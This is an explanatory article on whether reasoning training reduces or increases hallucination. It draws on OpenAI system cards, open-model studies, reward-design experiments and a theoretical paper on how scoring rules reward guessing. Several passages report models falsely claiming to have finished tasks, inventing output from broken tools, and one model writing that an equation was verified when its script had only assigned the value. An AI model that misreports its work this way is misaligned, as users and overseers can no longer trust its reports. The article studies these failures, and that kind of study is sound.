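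OpenAI was especially concerned about hallucinations in response to complex, open-ended questions, so it added LongFact and FActScore to its evaluations. It found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these benchmarks, whether or not the models could search. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was only slightly better than o3.

The model made a fifth as many errors as before in biographies written from memory, but nearly as many as before on short questions answered from memory. This may be because a long answer lets the model choose what to assert. It can leave the exact date of a marriage out of a biography without penalty, but a SimpleQA question can require that date. If so, the fivefold improvement comes mostly from better judgment about which facts to state, and much less from greater knowledge. Readers of the biography still benefit, unless they needed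 the missing date. OpenAI reported the error rate per claim, which by itself would not show how much the model left out.

This pattern fits the self-check account fairly well. Self-checking lets a model drop doubtful claims when it can do so without penalty, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

### Training a model to admit that it cannot do a task

OpenAI built the tasks that rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure around three situations in which earlier reasoning models had been particularly prone to deception:

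- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access or hardware, or a task too large to complete.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. Earlier models invented information when this happened.
- Requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that the user had not attached.

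OpenAI then measured how often each model responded deceptively in similar situations. The rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking with broken browsing tools, from 87% to 9% with missing images, and from 47% to 17% on the coding tasks. When OpenAI divided the coding tasks into 11 types of obstacle, gpt-5-thinking did better on 10.

These improvements are much larger than the one on SimpleQA, and they concern failures that can do more damage than a wrong date, since a user who is falsely told that a program has passed its tests may put it straight into use. But the tests closely resemble the training, so a model that has practiced with broken browsers ought to do well when OpenAI tests it with one. Other researchers designed AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable and badly posed questions. On it, the share of cases in which the model rightly abstained rose only from 44% to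 53%. The training seems to have taught the model to recognize certain kinds of impossibility much better than others.

The improvement continued in later models, at least through September 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. On slightly updated versions of both tests, OpenAI also found fewer failures in two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, than in their predecessors.

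The trend may since have reversed for coding. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen notes that the headline does not name the comparison model. If it was GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra could have lost half of the earlier fourfold improvement and still be better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

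### Factual errors after GPT-5

OpenAI has reported fewer factual errors for several later models, but it has changed both the prompts and the model it compares against.

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | o3 | Resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | Claim error rate 65% lower |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | Responses with a major error down from 8.8% to 5.8% |
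| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | "Slightly fewer" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three difficult sets | Roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | "Substantially fewer" |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from Aigazine's summary of the system card that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-5.1 Thinking made a major error in 8.8% of responses, up from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, the model it replaced. GPT-5.2's rate is 34% lower than GPT-5.1's and 21% lower than GPT-5's. The share of incorrect claims also rose and then fell, from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

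OpenAI's reported error rates for GPT-5 also changed between August and December 2025. The claim error rate fell from 4.5% to about a quarter of that, while the share of responses with a major error rose by half from 4.8%. An update to the model could hardly have moved the two so far in opposite directions. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it extracted claims. The December figures are useful for comparing the three models with one another, but combining them with the August figures to calculate the total improvement since o3 would be a mistake.

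The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes baseline safety tests that looked at deception but did not include a separate test of factual errors. OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used an automated grader to label the result. It treated this mainly as a check for serious deterioration and concluded that very significant increases in deception were unlikely.

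OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. The simulation showed about 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work than GPT-5.5. Both changes are smaller than the method's typical error. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, the rates typically differed from those in its actual conversations by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel part of that error, but perhaps not all of it.

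OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, measuring whether it made any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had complained about. It made only slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. New errors seem to have replaced many of the old ones.

OpenAI also found that when its employees used GPT-5.6 Sol for coding, serious misbehavior was rare but more common than with GPT-5.5. It included fabricated research results. In one case the model edited a research draft, writing that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that the script had only assigned the expected value. OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its employees use a lot. More reasoning may therefore have made such false reports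 more likely.

A month later OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, and the gain in factual accuracy looked much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each of three sets of prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, improved by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

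Some of the difference between "slightly fewer" and 60% presumably comes from the update itself. But the August comparison was also with a different model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which was built for quick replies and so was likely easier to beat. It was the natural comparison for ChatGPT users because it was the model they were about to lose.

GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had flagged an error, and it was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI found the same for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna against their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Shorter responses could explain part of the improvement in these two cheaper models. OpenAI notes that on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, their answers were about 45% and 35% shorter than their predecessors'. The hallucination test counted responses with at least one error, and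 a shorter response has fewer claims that could be wrong. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, cutting a response from 20 claims to 11 lowers its chance of containing an error from 33% to 20%, even though each claim is no more reliable. Length probably doesn't explain Astra's improvement, since its HealthBench answers were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 without some of its safety filters, was less likely than Mythos 5 to hallucinate about its inputs or falsely claim that it had finished a task. But it guessed more readily on closed-book questions, which produced more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and it declined only 2% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. It also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it believes under pressure.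 Mythos 5.1 resisted 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5. If reasoning training mainly taught models to check their answers, one would expect more abstention on doubtful facts.

### Whether reasoning is the cause

The main objection to all this evidence is that it compares whole products. GPT-5 differed from o3 in its training data, its use of search, how it was rewarded for admitting failure, and no doubt in many ways that OpenAI has not described. OpenAI says the changes intended to make GPT-6 Astra behave better ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could reduce hallucination even in a model that never wrote a reasoning trace.

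The 65% figure is a comparison with o3, which was also a reasoning model, so it can't show what happens when a developer adds reasoning to a model that lacks it. At most, it shows that OpenAI's later way of training reasoning models was better than its earlier one. o3 was also a weak baseline, since OpenAI had reported an unusually high hallucination rate for it at launch and later said that it sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences.

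OpenAI's fast GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, gives some idea of how much reliability can improve without reasoning. OpenAI does not list it as a reasoning model, but its claim error rate was 26% lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and 44% fewer of its responses had a major error. The GPT-5 reasoning model's reductions relative to o3 were larger, at 65% and 78%. The difference might be due to better reasoning, or to o3 having made more errors to begin with.

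Results at low effort settings also cast doubt on the idea that a model errs less because it spends longer checking. GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol at very low reasoning settings, where the model writes little before it answers. OpenAI says it ran its safety evaluations for the August update at the lowest settings in use, and if those included the hallucination tests, the 60% reduction also came with little reasoning. A defender of reasoning training could reply that models learn habits from reinforcement learning, such as caution about obscure dates, that persist even when the trace is short. Low settings also leave more room for improvement if models make the most errors there. But neither reply supports the idea that longer checking reduces errors.

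Tests built from older models' failures favor newer models, even when the newer ones are no better. If two equally good models each make errors on a random 10% of prompts, and a developer tests the second on only the prompts the first failed, the second will fail 10% of them and look ten times better. OpenAI's user-flagged conversations come from its "prior models." The bias in a comparison depends on how many of the flagged errors the older model produced, which OpenAI doesn't say. Results on the other two sets in the August update improved by about as much as those on the flagged set, which suggests that the bias was not large there.

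If GPT-6 Astra makes fewer false statements than GPT-5.6 Sol on the questions someone asks, it is the better choice for that person, whatever the reason. But the reason matters to anyone who wants to predict whether the next reasoning model will also improve, or whether raising the effort setting will make today's model more accurate. The system cards are weak evidence that reasoning caused the improvement, though they are much stronger evidence that most of OpenAI's newer models make fewer errors than the ones before them.

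The results of training on impossible tasks come closest to showing what caused an improvement. OpenAI changed the reward in three specific situations, and performance improved greatly in tests of those situations but hardly at all on short factual questions, which that training did not target. However, OpenAI compared the result with o3 rather than with an otherwise identical model without that training, so other changes may have contributed. Even if the reward caused the whole improvement, it was a reward for admitting failure, and a developer could give the same reward to a model that does not reason before it answers.

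## The case that reasoning training does not reduce hallucination, or increases it

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released four months before GPT-5, made more false statements about people than the earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI (2025) tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, and reported the results in the o3 and o4-mini system card. The wrong-answer rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1.

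| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong-answer share | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| No answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The last two rows are calculations. They assume that OpenAI divided both of its figures by all the questions and that the models abstained on the rest.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Its explanation for o3 was that the model "tends to make more claims overall," and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. The results fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. But o3's answers were also less likely to be right than o1's, and the explanation does not cover why o3 answered so many questions on which o1 abstained. OpenAI wrote that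 it needed more research to understand the cause.

The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 gave wrong answers 51% of the time and o1 44%. OpenAI's figure for o3 on the same test was 46% by August, so a seven-point difference is weak evidence. The 17-point difference on PersonQA is harder to dismiss, but outsiders can't examine the test. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, could find no published details of it and wasn't sure the result deserved dozens of headlines.

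This result, like GPT-5's improvement on o3, comes from comparing reasoning models with each other, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it shows that a newer reasoning model can be more accurate than its predecessor and also make more false statements.

### Open models with and without reasoning

With open models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can make a closer comparison by testing a reasoning model against a similar model without reasoning training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared two such pairs on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. An automated grader checked each claim with a web search.

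| Model | Claims without support | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55% | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49% | 22 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 62% | 27 |

The rates are high partly because some prompts are deliberately difficult and because a true claim counts against a model if the search finds no support for it. OpenAI's account of o3 fits QwQ, which made more supported and more unsupported claims than its counterpart, but not DeepSeek-R1, which made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and still had a higher error rate.

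Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is training that concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects facts. They also had GPT-4o compare the responses, and it rated QwQ's more helpful than its counterpart's 68% of the time. Training a model on preferences like these would reward the less accurate responses.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six such pairs on three other tests and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 45%. Some of their other results may not reflect hallucination alone. On HaluEval, a model picks the true answer from two candidates, so random guessing should score about 50%. QwQ scored 30% and one small reasoning model scored 12%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often made a different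 kind of error, failing to answer in the required format.

### Training that gives nothing for "I don't know"

A simple explanation for these results is that outcome rewards favor guessing, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average in training than abstaining.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reasoning training increases hallucination, using math problems that have no answer. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. In a sample they checked by hand, 87% of the changes had worked. They then used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the original problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know"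 if the model didn't know the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test before reasoning training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. But the models did not abstain much before training, and the test counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format, so it would have counted a response that called the problem incomplete as a hallucination.

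Shi and colleagues also largely undid the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The three larger models then declined to answer 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the smallest declined only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, and by up to ten on one small set. Two of the models also declined more than 90% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the solvable problems in the tests were all mathematics or physics, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would also decline answerable factual questions.

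*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of questions. It draws more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, and a model should abstain on them because the premise is false, nobody knows the answer, or an essential detail is missing. For example, a model should abstain when asked for a dog's dose of prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight.

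"AbstentionBench" compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models underlying them. The reasoning models' rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to improve performance. Letting one of them, s1.1, write a longer reasoning trace made it more accurate on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

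However, both models learned to reason by imitating examples of reasoning from other models, not through reinforcement learning, so an outcome reward can't have caused the 24% drop directly. Better evidence on the effect of outcome rewards comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier stages, which used demonstrations and preferences, mostly improved abstention, while the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse.

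The models often seem to detect a problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found many expressions of doubt in reasoning traces that still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Hu and colleagues' survey cites work in which models identified a missing premise early, then speculated at length about what the user had meant.

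If models already detect the problem, developers may mainly need to encourage them to report it. In the AbstentionBench tests, even a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### False premises in the trace

A reasoning trace can also mislead a model by introducing an unsupported premise that later steps build on. In one problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the words "starting with 1," which leaves the problem with several possible answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed, for no reason, that there were 18 numbers on the board,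 did the algebra correctly from there, and answered 37. Assuming 35 numbers would have given 21. Rechecking the algebra would not have exposed the mistake, because the only unsupported step was the initial assumption.

A longer reasoning trace has more places for a false premise to enter, and later steps then rely on it. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

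Ignorance doesn't explain all of these false steps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave two small Qwen3 models 2,500 problems and had a much larger model find the false step in each failed trace. If the error was factual, the larger model turned it into a separate question, which the researchers put to the original model. Nearly 70% of the hallucinations involved facts that the model got right when asked separately. The surrounding text may have misled it, but 70% probably overstates the effect of context, because a model that is right about a fact only half the time will sometimes get it wrong in the trace and right on the second attempt.

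Reasoning can replace a correct answer with a false one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. One model correctly answered Australia when it was asked which country administers Christmas Island and replied directly. When it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

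On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reasoning changed 7.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers from right to wrong and 11.7% from wrong to right. The newly wrong answers were about one in seven of those it got right without reasoning, although some answers would change between any two runs. False premises in the trace therefore explain some hallucinations, but reasoning made all five model sizes that Wang and colleagues tested more accurate on these questions.

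### Models that memorize their own false guesses

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model the false statements it makes while reasoning. If the final answer is right, an outcome reward makes the whole trace more likely, including any falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) illustrate this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* with a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim and still reaches the correct answer.

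To measure the effect, the researchers trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families on two sets of questions, TriviaQA and QuALITY, the second of which asks about particular stories and articles. During training, they collected false facts from traces that ended in a right answer. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false fact among the options, then gave the question to copies of the model saved before and after it had learned from that trace. As a control, they did the same with false facts from traces on questions outside the training set.

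On average, the models picked the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards, compared with 0.17 points for the control. The increase was larger than the control's in all six models and on both sets of questions. Backtracking protects the answer the user sees, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the mistake. On TriviaQA, where Atmakuru and Goyal could make the comparison, the models memorized falsehoods they had retracted almost as strongly as those they hadn't, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points.

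Memorization was generally strongest on the hardest questions, possibly because of how the training method scores attempts. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a share p of the attempts are right, each right attempt gets a score of

√((1 − p) / p)

A correct attempt scores 2.65 when one attempt in eight is right, and 0.38 when seven in eight are. A rare success therefore pushes the model seven times as hard as a common one toward repeating everything in the trace.

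The models also became less likely to reject a falsehood. In a version of the test where "none of the above" was the correct choice, they chose it 7.2 points less often after training had rewarded the false fact. A second round of training did not generally erase what they had memorized. Atmakuru and Goyal tested only one remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and it reduced the effect on QuALITY only from 5.7 to 5.1 points. They suggest supervising the trace itself, but warn that penalizing every false statement might discourage the exploration that makes reasoning useful.

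It isn't clear how much this adds to the hallucinations users see. As Atmakuru and Goyal point out, a model that picks a falsehood from a list won't necessarily state it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to generate the rewarded falsehoods. Part of the difference from the control could also come from training on a question at all, rather than from rewarding the false sentence, because the control's false facts came from questions the models never trained on. Two rounds of the same training also improved accuracy on unseen questions, by about 3% on TriviaQA and 9% on QuALITY, so the models may have memorized some falsehoods and still become more reliable overall.

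The problem does not disappear in larger models, even though they store more facts. On TriviaQA, 42% of the sentences in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's traces contained a false fact, compared with 27% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model thus had fewer of its own falsehoods to learn from, but it memorized them at least as readily as the smaller model did.

### Changing what training rewards

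Developers don't have to reward only the final answer. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about factual questions, and built this reward for its long answers:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those that are supported. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance counts.

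The relevance term matters because a model can earn a high factual score without being helpful. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of its answer with true statements about immigration law. In the main version of the training, which left out the detail term, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 68%. The average number of supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29, while the number of unsupported claims fell by about half. So a model can become more factual while learning to reason. But automated graders produced all of these figures. The experiment also didn't use the same reward to train a model to answer without a reasoning trace, so it doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

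Li and Ng instead score each sentence in the trace to set the reward, adding credit when the supplied evidence supports it and subtracting credit when the evidence contradicts it. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 65% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues keep a reward for the final answer but compare each attempt with a group that includes answers given both with and without reasoning. For every question, the model makes six attempts with a reasoning trace and two without. A right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose three of the six reasoned attempts are right. If they are compared only with one another, each right attempt is 1 above the average and each wrong one is 1 below. If both direct answers are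 right, including them raises the average, so a right reasoned attempt is only 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 1.25 below. Training therefore encourages reasoning on questions where it helps and discourages it where the model does better without it.

Across six factual tests, this method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it to 27.9%. The gains depended on training on questions where the two ways of answering gave clearly different results. With randomly chosen questions, the 4-billion-parameter model hardly improved. The method also does not reward abstaining, so it may make a model more accurate without making it more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer.

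Ordinary outcome rewards don't always increase hallucination. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* trained a 4-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO on a mix of mathematics and factual questions, and its scores on three hallucination tests improved slightly. The choice of training questions may matter as well as the reward.

All of these attempts to repair the training used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for leading commercial models. GPT-5's improvement over o3 suggests that a large developer can reduce such errors when it tries, although newer models don't all abstain more, as the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

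## The case that scoring rules are the main cause

Several of these experiments reduced hallucination by changing what training rewarded. A third view is that models make up answers mainly because training and tests reward guessing. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech set out this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a mathematical paper from September 2025. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

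The explanation has two parts. Hallucinations originate in pretraining, because a model that closely imitates its training text will make some errors even if the text contains none. They persist through later training because a guess scores better on average than "I don't know."

### Errors that come from imitating text

Producing a valid response is in a sense at least as hard as recognizing one, because a model that reliably produces valid responses must avoid all the invalid ones. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier that labels responses valid or invalid. They imagine a test in which half the examples are text of the kind the model learned from, which they assume is free of errors, and half are random wrong responses that look plausible. The classifier accepts a response if the language model would produce it with a probability above 1/E.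 They prove that:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

The generation error is the probability that the model produces an invalid response, and the classification error is the share of test examples that the classifier mislabels. V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability of the responses the classifier accepts under the model and their total probability in the real text.

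The factor of two comes from the design of the test, half of which is divided equally among the wrong responses. If a prompt has E wrong responses, each makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The classifier accepts one of them only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the test.

Suppose the classifier rejects valid responses that make up 20% of the real text. They are 10% of the test, so the classification error is 10%. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its own probability to responses the classifier rejects. Almost all of that 20% must be errors, because there are at most V valid responses per prompt and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E.

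For birthdays, E is 364 and V is 2, since both the right date and "I don't know" are valid. V/E is then about 0.5%, and the model must be wrong at least 19.5% of the time. A model that picked a random date for each unfamiliar person would be wrong 19.9% of the time, which is close to this bound.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model gave too little total probability to the accepted responses, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

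Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters difficult. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling out the word in its reasoning trace. Reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

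### Facts that appear only once

A method devised by Alan Turing can use the data a model has seen to estimate how many facts it has never seen. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next item will be new.

Suppose a training set has ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different stranger's. The people who appear only once account for 30% of the statements, so the chance that the next statement is about someone new is also about 30%. A model that imitates the text will still give a date for that person, and it will almost certainly be wrong.

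In the proof, facts seen only once matter because they indicate how many others are missing. The proof does not claim that models forget the facts they have seen once, and a model might remember all three strangers' birthdays perfectly.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

generation error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose prompt appears with an answer only once. With ten examples, the third term is so large that the bound is useless. With 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people who appear once, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million, it is about 8% minus δ. The often repeated rule that a model will hallucinate at least 20% of the time if it sees 20% of facts only once is therefore an approximation for very large training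 sets.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no semantic notion of truth. Under their definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The newer proof divides responses into valid and invalid and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates further.

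### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Further training could in principle make a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. But a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else favors guessing over abstaining, just as an outcome reward does. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the remaining 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. Model B scores 70 and Model A scores 60, although Model B also gives 30 false answers. A developer that chose between them by accuracy would release Model B.

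Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." These included SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. The exception, WildBench, uses a rubric to grade responses to users' requests, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable response that contains a hallucination. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

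The argument is strongest for training, where an outcome reward directly makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A public benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through what developers decide to train for and release. Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment to measure that influence, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. They reprint a result showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That fits their account, although reinforcement learning also changed other things about the model.

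### Setting a penalty from a confidence threshold

The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model how large the penalty is. The instructions announce a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). A model that believes its answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

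Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive only when p exceeds t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
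| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

A fixed penalty of λ for each wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). The net score of AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 for each wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%, which is lenient for medicine or law. A model gains on average by answering when it is only 51% sure. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's 790 correct and 120 wrong answers per 1,000 questions would total −290, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon's total would stay above 200. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the instructions had included that penalty.

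Penalizing errors is an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams do it, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold, because otherwise a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses could each be best, depending on the unstated penalty. They also want penalties in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since a separate hallucination test won't change much if all the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

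AA-Omniscience doesn't fully meet either condition, because its instructions don't give the size of the penalty and it is a separate test. However, it is part of the Intelligence Index, so a prominent general ranking includes some penalty for guessing.

An announced threshold also gives evaluators a new test, in which they ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's answers are right at least as often as each threshold requires. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. It avoids asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which can produce odd statements such as being 1/365 certain of a birthday. But it still sorts every response into correct, wrong or "I don't know", so it doesn't work well for responses that hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user a question.

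### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI argues that models can avoid hallucinating despite a lower bound on errors, because they can abstain when uncertain. Accuracy, however, will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

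The bound allows for such systems through δ. Suppose the model that has never learned 20% of the birthdays says "I don't know" whenever one of them comes up. It makes no errors, but it no longer imitates the training text, which states a date in those places. Its δ is about 20%, which reduces the bound to about zero. So the theorem gives a meaningful bound only for models that still imitate their training text closely, as they do straight after pretraining.

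"Calibrated" in the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper refers to this match with the text, not to the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The model that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays can therefore be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense without ever inventing a date.

Some researchers base a claim of inevitability on the theory of computation instead, most notably Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024). The idea is to number all possible models, then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

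That argument's definition of hallucination includes any failure to give the correct answer, so abstaining doesn't help. If an honest "I don't know" is not a hallucination, the two positions are compatible. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. But a program can run another one for an hour, then output "stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. This program is never wrong, although it leaves many questions unanswered.

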